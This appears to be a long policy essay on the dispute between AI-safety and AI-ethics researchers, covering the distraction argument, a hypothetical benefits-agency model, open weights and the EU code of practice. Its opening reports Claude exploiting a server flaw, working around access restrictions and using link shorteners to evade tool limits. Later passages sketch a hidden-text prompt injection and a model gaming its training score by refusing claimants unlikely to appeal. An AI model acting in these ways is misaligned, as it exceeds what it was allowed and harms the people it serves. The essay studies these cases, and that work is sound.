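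In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude, drawn from both testing and the company's own everyday use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

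Some of these actions happened in everyday use, so people can't dismiss them all as products of scenarios researchers wrote to tempt the model. But they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. An impatient employee might also use a link shortener to get around a limit. A much more capable system with the same habit could do far more damage, but the habit is not evidence of a plan. Outsiders also have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for how minor the cases were, because it withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

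### A low risk, for now

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, assessed whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, that they were unlikely to do so through misalignment. Its case included claims that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely.

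Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

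The review therefore supports the view that catastrophe was not imminent in the summer of 2026. It offers little reassurance about later models, because limited ability protects people only until the models improve. METR had given a similar reason a year earlier for judging the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

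Jurkovic and colleagues did not show that the models had dangerous goals, and their review was not a full investigation. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their review as "relatively lightweight" and gave the company a right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had wider access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies.

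METR's president, Chris Painter, also wants more evidence from records. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". People who worry about catastrophe and people who study biased software should easily agree on this.

### Why present harm is hard to count

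Present harms leave records only if somebody notices them. Robert Williams knew that the police had arrested him, but an applicant rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved. Even people who know they were harmed may lack the time or money to complain.

Anthropic had a great advantage in looking for break-ins because it kept transcripts of what its models did. Even so, its first search missed one of the four, which happened in January 2026 and became known only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Few employers or benefits offices could search their own decisions as thoroughly.

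Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent lists. Suppose 60 people complain that a benefits program wrongly refused them, and an auditor who checks files at random finds 50 wrongful refusals, 15 of them among the people who complained. The people who complained account for 30% of the auditor's cases. If they also account for 30% of all cases, the total is about 200, and 105 people are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if the auditor is more likely to find the cases of people who complained.

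Even a complete list of victims may not settle what caused the harm. In another invented case, an employer starts using a program to screen applicants, and the share of women it hires falls from 40% to 34%. Critics blame the program. The employer replies that it also stopped offering part-time jobs that year. Researchers could test the program by giving it identical applications under men's and women's names, the same basic method Anthropic used when it changed the evidence and ran Mythos 5 again. But they would need access to the program, which the employer may refuse.

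### Findings that should change minds

Some existing results should already have changed people's minds. AI agents from several companies broke into real systems, which is evidence against the view that loss of control is pure fiction. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise behind its worst break-in, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. This drop is encouraging and counts against the expectation that every new model will be more dangerous. It is not conclusive, because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the rebuilt exercise.

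People who judge AI risk by recorded harm should become much more worried if investigators find an agent that pursued a goal nobody had given it, across several unrelated tasks, and hid this from its developer. They should also worry if METR reports that models can now cause a catastrophe while safeguards are still inadequate, since that would remove METR's main reason for calling the risk low.

People who fear catastrophe should become less worried if models' unauthorised actions keep getting rarer over several generations of more capable models. The decline would have to show up in real use, in logs that outsiders can search, and developers would have to predict it from their tests before each release. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not be reassured even then, because they distrust any test of a weaker system. They would need to name some other observation that could lower their estimate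 of the risk. Someone who will accept only a recorded catastrophe as evidence of danger has a worse problem, because she could not discover her mistake in time to act.

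## Whether worry about future risk draws attention from present harm

The *distraction argument* holds that a warning about a future catastrophe, even a correct one, could do damage today by drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms. Gebru and her co-authors used it against the pause letter in 2023. Critics of AI safety have repeated it ever since, mostly without evidence, and defenders have often denied it with just as little. The argument is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least parts of it.

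### Three claims in one argument

The argument holds only if attention and money are limited, talk of catastrophe takes a share of them, and that share would otherwise go to the present harms of AI.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *AI and the falling sky* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2024) that the risk of extinction makes headlines, so people give it too much weight and neglect biased algorithms, chatbots' false statements, the loss of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They begin with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, and the hare decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede that nearly carries the other animals into the sea. Their examples of present harm include a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender, and a lawyer whom a US court fined $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT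 had invented. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post about the paper, they write that catastrophe "sells too well". They still want people to consider extinction, but through a "wide-angle lens" that also takes in present harms, AI's benefits and other great dangers, such as nuclear weapons.

The paper argues that attention has shifted but doesn't measure the shift, and a poll it cites is slight evidence against the claim. In 2023, the year of the two letters, the journal Nature polled 1,600 scientists about AI in research, and most worried about near-term problems such as entrenched bias (58%) and easier fraud (55%). Those worries were still common despite the talk of extinction, though nobody knows what the scientists would have said a year earlier.

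The third claim concerns money for causes outside AI. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why effective altruists would pay for anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If donors do move money from malaria to AI safety, people at risk of malaria lose it, but funding for research on biased software doesn't fall, because that research was never going to get the money. This may be a serious objection to effective altruism, but it isn't evidence that AI safety takes money from AI ethics.

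Häggström points out that more attention to one field could hurt or help a neighbouring one. Suppose newspapers print 20 stories a month about AI catastrophe and 80 about present harms, and then an alarming open letter raises the number about catastrophe to 50. If editors have room for only 100 stories about AI, those about present harms fall to 50. If the letter increases interest in AI and editors print 150 stories, those about present harms rise to 100. Coverage of present harms falls only if the total grows by less than 30 stories.

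### What people think after reading about extinction

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

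Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Not every study included every question. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

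| Rating | Study 1 (February) | Study 2 (May) | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it, but they didn't think it was any less capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in the June study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

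The drop of 0.42 points in May is the one result that supports the distraction argument. After the correction, its *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The correction was reasonable, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. The drop also did not reappear in June. The published figures for June imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small effect is still possible. The two studies also differed in method, since each person rated one statement about each kind of harm in May and all of the statements in June.

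Friedrich instead varied the order of questions in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, a four-week course project from 2023. He asked 82 students about AI safety and AI bias. Those who answered the safety questions first supported policy against AI bias more strongly, with a standardised effect of 0.23. Answering the bias questions first made no significant difference to students' views on safety. Students who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28).

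Friedrich measured how important the students thought each problem was, and how much they supported policy and research funding to address it. Three measures and two possible orders make six comparisons. Even if the order had no effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would look significant. His survey shows no sign of distraction, but it is weak evidence that talk of AI safety helps AI ethics.

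No other team appears to have repeated the Zurich experiments. In a related study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about closer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. If they are right, extinction competes rather poorly with these harms for the public's concern.

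Some people have read too much into the Zurich result. Hoes said in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further, reporting that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". Hoes is not an enthusiast for the side that worries about future risk, and she called the threat "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper.

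She was right to be careful, because the experiments left out the most obvious way for distraction to happen, which is that a story about extinction takes another story's place on the front page. In the experiments, the alternative to reading about extinction was reading nothing, so it didn't replace reading about bias. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms would come closer to testing this. Reading five headlines at one sitting is also a poor substitute for months of coverage. The participants were members of the public, not officials or donors, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

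### Worry and attention can part ways

Psychologists have asked a similar question about climate change. According to the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so worry about a new threat reduces worry about an old one. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a natural experiment. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* that as attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. If people respond to AI in the same way, a survey of how worried they are could miss a loss of attention.

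AI may be different, because its dangers are more closely related to one another than a virus is to the climate. Someone who reads about an AI agent that escaped its developers may go on to read about biased software. Total attention to AI has also grown. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* examined 5,846 news articles from the year around ChatGPT's launch and found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after it. With ten times as much coverage, present harms could lose half their share and still get five times as many stories. But that growth followed a product launch, so it doesn't show that talk of extinction increases total attention to AI.

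Extinction has not dominated news coverage of AI. In a sample of articles from 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 7.24%, while privacy accounted for 13.6% and discrimination for 13.0%. It seems more plausible that future risk draws attention from present harm in right-leaning US outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found little coverage of the safety and failures of AI systems, and the coverage in right-leaning outlets centred on mass harm or extinction, so their readers may have seen little about ordinary malfunctions.

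These figures can't show what editors would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Since they were collected, AI agents have broken into real companies and US lawmakers have proposed a ban on superintelligence, so extinction may well take up a larger share of the news now.

### Legislators' time and funders' money

The distraction argument is most plausible for institutions, because a parliament sits for a limited number of days and a foundation has a fixed budget. But there is much less evidence about institutions.

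Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument as a claim about companies and governments. On their account, critics believe that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from addressing present harms.

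They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than fear of extinction. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. As for politicians, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

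Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about discrimination might pay to remove biased material from the training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might consider useless.

Their examples show that governments did not ignore present harms, but not that governments did as much as they would have without the talk of extinction. The reconstruction also makes the critics' case more complicated than necessary. A minister has limited time, so an afternoon she spends on extinction is not available for present harms, even if no company is trying to distract her.

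The clearest example of future risk drawing attention from present harm is probably the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes could better handle harms in those areas, which is sensible if those processes work. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) describes a wider "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that some of the most influential international initiatives discuss.

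Later studies suggest that treating AI as an engineering problem can also draw officials' attention from present harms, even if they never consider human extinction. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, while governments still did too little about surveillance, discrimination and intimidation. The safety measures it describes mostly concern reliability, security and system failure rather than extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, found that policymakers framed risks in narrow technical terms and overlooked the low-paid workers who label data. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that developers, government institutes and non-profits now decide which risks get a benchmark, and argues that racism against Black people has catastrophic effects whether or not AI safety counts them.

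Grants are the most direct evidence about money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the two letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. So funding for this work continued, at least at first. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, and grants from a foundation that never meant to fund research on extinction can't show whether such research displaces work on current harms.

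A better test would compare how a funder with a single budget for AI spent it before and after becoming worried about extinction. Researchers could also count the hours legislative committees spent on each kind of harm before and after the letters. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

### Whether the conflict is a misunderstanding

In a chapter on the two fields, published in its final form in 2026, Häggström says he thinks the conflict rests "mostly on misunderstandings", because people wrongly assume that attention and resources are fixed. He cites Friedrich's experiment and an informal analysis from December 2023 that found AI ethics had gained attention and money that year. Swoboda and colleagues rely on the same analysis, so the two works are not independent evidence. Häggström calls the evidence inconclusive.

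He thinks the more important question is whether the existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of AI safety, has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on reducing it is wasted, no matter who would have received that money otherwise. If she is wrong, some loss of attention to other problems may be worth accepting. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) similarly advise separating the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk.

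Häggström wants the two groups to unite against *accelerationists*, such as Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, who fear above all that caution and regulation will slow AI down. He admits other alliances are possible. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun joined Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who thinks talk of extinction takes attention from more important things, against Bengio and Max Tegmark. Torres puts AI safety and accelerationism on the same side, predicting that safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström used to find this absurd but now sees some support for it, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and kept racing.

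A common opponent gives the two groups a reason to resist a law that would remove all rules on AI. It helps them less when a committee has time for only one bill and each group has written its own. Häggström, who says his "true heart" is mostly in AI safety, puts much of the blame on ethicists for dismissing the risk without good arguments. He also thinks his own side should talk less about distant generations, because mentioning them makes the danger sound less urgent.

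### The same worry in reverse

People who fear catastrophe could complain that attention to present harms takes time away from preparing for it. Häggström expected to find this complaint as often as the reverse, but found few examples. Apart from an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky, the closest was Hinton's statement that the replacement of humanity was a more serious threat than bias, but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) responds to a Nature editorial's call to stop talking about doomsday. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and recommends that specialists coordinate their work because working separately is inefficient.

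The opposite worry, that present harm draws attention from future risk, also has a plausible mechanism. Swoboda and colleagues think politicians attend to present harms because of elections, and companies because of their brands. Victims of a deepfake can vote, and a biased image generator embarrasses its maker, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims yet. Newsom's decisions in California fit this pattern but don't prove it. He explained his veto by the burden on companies and the bill's neglect of smaller models, and nothing suggests that he would have signed it if there had been no deepfakes to deal with. Friedrich's 82 students were no less concerned about AI safety after answering questions about bias. Hoes and Gilardi have relevant data on far more people. One of their groups read only about immediate dangers and then rated existential ones too, but their article concentrates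 on the effects of the extinction headlines.

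## Where the two camps recommend different remedies

Researchers from the two camps would often recommend different remedies, even to a government that takes present and future harms equally seriously. In a hypothetical case, a public agency uses a language model to approve or refuse claims for a disability benefit, based on each application and the accompanying doctors' letters. The agency announces that the model makes the right decision for 96% of the people who are entitled to the benefit.

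### Two inspections of one benefits agency

An ethics researcher would ask who the other 4% are. Suppose 10,000 entitled people apply, 9,000 writing in their first language and 1,000 in their second. She would also compare the model with the caseworkers who used to do the job.

| | First-language claimants | Second-language claimants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who apply | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
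| Wrongful refusals by caseworkers | 720 (8%) | 80 (8%) | 800 (8%) |
| Wrongful refusals by the model | 180 (2%) | 200 (20%) | 380 (3.8%) |
| Model's refusals that survive appeal | 72 (0.8%) | 150 (15%) | 222 (2.2%) |

The model makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the caseworkers did. But second-language claimants, a tenth of the total, now receive more than half of the wrongful refusals, and their risk of being wrongly refused has risen from 8% to 20%. An update that halved the model's errors on first-language claims would raise its average accuracy to 97.1% without helping second-language claimants.

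A right of appeal would help first-language claimants more than the others. The last row shows the result if 60% of wrongly refused first-language claimants appeal and win, but only 25% of the others, who may not understand the letter. Appeals would then widen the gap between the groups from tenfold to almost twentyfold. The ethics researcher would therefore probably want a caseworker to check every refusal before the agency sends it. She would also ask whether the agency should use the model at all. On these figures, the agency would do best to use it only for first-language claims and leave the rest to caseworkers, which would cut wrongful refusals to 260.

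A safety researcher would look for ways the model could fail even if it did well on last year's claims. For example, a flood might destroy a town's records, and the model might reject all of the thousands of people who then apply without the usual documents. To guard against this, he would test the model on invented claims unlike any it had seen, and have it pass unfamiliar ones to a caseworker. He would also try to manipulate it, because a criminal could hide an instruction to approve the claim in white text in a doctor's letter, and language models don't reliably distinguish text they should assess from instructions they should follow.

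Then he would check what the agency rewards the model for. Suppose the agency keeps training the model and scores it higher when fewer of its decisions are overturned. At the appeal rates above, 100 wrongful refusals lead to 60 successful appeals among first-language claimants but only 25 among second-language claimants. The model can therefore improve its score by refusing people who seldom appeal, although nobody told it to discriminate. The safety researcher's check would reveal a cause of the damage shown in the ethics researcher's table.

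Finally, he would want the agency to monitor the model and keep enough caseworkers to replace it if necessary. If staff rechecked a random 1% of these claims, they would see about ten from second-language claimants and perhaps two wrongful refusals, too few to notice a pattern. They would need to check more claims from that group, so somebody would have to tell them which group it is.

### The same tools for different ends

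Both researchers would want explanations of the model's decisions, but they would use them differently. A claimant needs to know which rule she failed and what she can do about it. If the agency tells her that her doctor's letter is too old, she can send a new one. A developer needs to know what drove the decision, which might have been the claimant's spelling mistakes. Even then, a language model can produce a fluent paragraph about the doctor's letter, and the claimant would appeal against the wrong thing. So the developer's explanation also matters to her, even if she could never read it.

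The two uses can conflict. A precise public account of how the model decides would help honest claimants, but it would also show criminals what to forge. The agency could reasonably give each refused claimant the full reasons her claim was refused without publishing everything that triggers a fraud check.

When a model earns high ratings in training on human feedback, safety researchers mostly ask whether it will still do what its raters want when nobody is rating it, while ethics researchers ask who the raters were. If the agency's managers rate the model and prefer decisions that save money, it could obey them perfectly and still treat claimants badly. If claimants rate it, the agency has consulted the right people, but the model may learn only to sound sympathetic.

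Bristow and colleagues list further problems that the word "alignment" can hide. People who have long been badly treated may learn to expect little, so a claimant used to curt refusals might give one a good rating. A population may also have no consistent collective preference for a model to learn. Suppose managers rank three styles of letter as short, legal, detailed; caseworkers rank them legal, detailed, short; and claimants rank them detailed, short, legal. Two of the three groups prefer short to legal, two prefer legal to detailed, and two prefer detailed to short. Whichever style the model learns, two groups would prefer the same alternative. More accurate training cannot solve this, because somebody has to decide whose ranking counts.

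### Open weights

The camps are more likely to disagree over laws. One dispute is about a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

Many safety researchers oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, because nobody can take them back. If a model turns out to help people make pathogens, its developer can switch off an online service but not the copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. Even in the benefits case, a criminal with his own copy could try thousands of forged letters until one worked.

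Ethics researchers more often favour openness, because it lets outsiders check a company's work and makes people less dependent on a few firms. With open weights, the agency could keep medical records on its own machines, and an auditor could rerun last year's claims on exactly the same model. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) give the example of LAION-5B, a large collection of training images in which outside researchers could find child sexual abuse material only because the collection was open.

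But people also use AI models to make fake nude pictures of real adults and children, and a developer cannot take a published model back from them. David Evan Harris, one of the three, has argued elsewhere for restrictions on open release, partly for this reason. EleutherAI is an exception on the safety side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included it among the organisations whose papers represent AI safety, but it publishes the weights of its language models so that others can study them. Yann LeCun, who has been one of the best-known defenders of open release, dismisses the risk of extinction but hardly belongs to the ethics camp.

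The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, takes a middle course. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models. The code allows companies to publish model weights, but its examples of suitable safeguards include withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually. It also doesn't require a company to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little.

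### Licences, computing power and bans

A licensing scheme would require companies to get a government's permission before training or releasing an advanced model. People who fear irreversible harm like this because the check comes before the damage. Critics reply that large companies can afford the paperwork and small rivals can't, and that licensing a model does little to establish whether a benefits agency should use it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of AI hype, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. Sam Altman asked the same hearing for a licensing agency, though it was easy to suspect him of wanting protection from competitors.

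Lawmakers then need to decide which models the rules cover. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate this number before training by multiplying the number of weights by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion fragments would put it just above.

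Safety researchers like such a rule because officials can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do. Ethics researchers think it measures the wrong thing. The benefits agency could do all the damage in the table with a small model, because the harm depends on how many people the model judges and how well it judges them.

Even for its intended purpose, the threshold can cover too few models or too many. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, rivalled some of the most advanced models but apparently used too little computing power to qualify. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter worried that the threshold would cover too many models. They had assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the threshold. They suggested adding tests of capability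 and letting companies contest the presumption that a model above the threshold qualifies. The EU can also designate a model because of its reach, including how many people use it, which is closer to what an ethics researcher would measure.

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter and the ban on superintelligence that MIRI's leaders want both go further than a licence. Those who start from present harms are more likely to want a ban on a particular use, such as refusing benefits without human review. The AI Act already bans some uses, and companies had to comply with its list of prohibited practices by February 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

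Banning a particular use of AI leaves the technology in place, so it does not help if the danger is that the technology will escape control. The benefits agency could have kept running its model under a ban on more powerful ones. But people can want companies to stop building AI systems either because they think the systems are dangerously capable or because they think they are dangerously flawed. Torres, one of AI safety's critics, has supported a moratorium, while Nora Belrose, then a safety researcher at EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire because researchers learn to align models by working on capable ones.

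### Audits, incident reports and liability

The camps often agree on less drastic measures. Bristow and colleagues find that both want strong regulation, support many of the same proposals and doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously.

Both camps have reason to want outside audits, because a company that tests its own product may not look hard for faults. Under the EU code, qualified outsiders must test an advanced model unless it is similar to one already found safe or the company has searched for evaluators and failed to find any. After release, the company must give some independent researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already found safe. The company may not retaliate against them for what they publish if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business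 days. This access gives researchers some of the benefits of open weights without making the weights public.

Incident reports can also cover both camps' concerns. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. They would have five days if a model copied its own weights out of secure storage, ten for grave physical harm to a person, and fifteen for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The same office would receive all these reports. But a break-in usually leaves a trace the same day, while the benefits agency might need months of figures to discover an incident.

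Liability, the duty to pay for damage, appeals to ethics researchers because it compensates victims and to safety researchers because it makes carelessness expensive. It works less well for the largest harms. A company worth €100 billion that causes €10 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. This is the best argument for adding some form of prior approval. In the benefits case, the harder problem is deciding whether the agency, the firm that built its software or the developer of the model should pay.

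### Which risks the EU made companies assess

The EU code is a case where people who agreed on testing had to decide what companies must test for. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of technology companies' power, chaired the group on governance.

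Companies that sign the final code's safety chapter must assess four risks for every model it covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Discrimination is not one of the four, but companies must also list other risks that could be systemic, and discrimination can be among them. They must consider risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination and privacy, and the list of possible causes includes "discriminatory bias". Companies then decide which of these risks are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Only risks that meet these conditions go on to full testing.

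Suppose the benefits agency's model is advanced enough for the code to apply. Its developer must test whether the model could escape human control. The developer must also consider discrimination, but could argue that this risk is not specific to advanced capabilities because older and weaker models discriminate too. If the EU's AI Office accepted that argument, this part of the code would not require the developer to test for the gap between first- and second-language claimants.

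Discrimination had a stronger position in the first draft, of November 2024, which included large-scale illegal discrimination in the list of risks that companies had to treat as systemic. Even so, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over proven harms to rights. Hugging Face similarly warned in *EU AI Act* that risks with better evidence would get too few resources.

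In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", along with privacy and child sexual abuse material. Oliver and colleagues explained that they wanted the compulsory list to cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also called some of the removed risks serious, but thought they were better covered by other laws, including the AI Act's rules for finished products and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

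Several negotiators of the AI Act protested. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement. They argued that a model's capabilities help decide whether the rules apply to it, and that if they do, its developer must assess every systemic risk, including those to fundamental rights. Fortune (2025) reported that American AI companies had stepped up lobbying against parts of the Act, and that the lawmakers worried the Commission might be trying to please the Trump administration.

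The Act's definition of systemic risk supports the drafters, because it covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. But the Act's introductory recitals support the negotiators, because they mention harmful bias and discrimination as examples. A recital helps to interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the drafters probably had the better reading of the definition, even if the negotiators are right about what they meant.

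CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) challenges both of the drafters' reasons. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also become more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, greater capability won't necessarily eliminate discrimination and may worsen it. This research doesn't fully show that the risk is specific to advanced models, since smaller ones are prejudiced too.

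CDT's answer about the other laws is stronger. The platform law's duty to assess risks applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital-markets law applies only to companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers. How far data-protection law applies to a model depends on the case. The AI Act's rules for finished products mostly bind those who build or use the product, and they may be unable to correct a fault in the underlying model.

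The drafters' argument works fairly well in the benefits case. The AI Act classes software that decides who gets public benefits as high-risk, and a public agency that uses it has to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The agency could find the gap in the table and send second-language claims to caseworkers. But it couldn't retrain the model, and CDT complained that under the third draft the developer would not have to tell the agency what bias checks had been done. If 500 organisations built products on the same model, each would have to discover the problem for itself. Testing the model once, before release, would be cheaper and would protect people whose agency never checked for the problem.

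The final version partly addressed the critics' objections, since companies now have to consider rights when they draw up their list. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who had signed the protest letter, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human-rights group WITNESS, calls the code a significant step but criticises the closed-door talks with industry during the drafting. The technology trade group CCIA still thought the burden on companies "disproportionate", IPWatchdog reported. Benifei replied that the companies had won important concessions and had no excuse not to follow the code.

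## The standing of each camp among researchers, funders, companies and governments

Negotiations like the one over the EU's code of practice depend partly on which camp can show it has experts, money and voters behind it. Each camp can cite a survey of thousands of AI researchers, and the two surveys seem to contradict each other.

### What AI researchers expect and what worries them

People who fear extinction usually cite a survey run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording the question differently for each of three random groups. The group asked about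 AI advances in general gave a median answer of 5%, and 47% of that group said at least 10%. The median was also 5% in the group asked about the next hundred years, and it was 10% in the group asked about people's inability to control AI as the cause.

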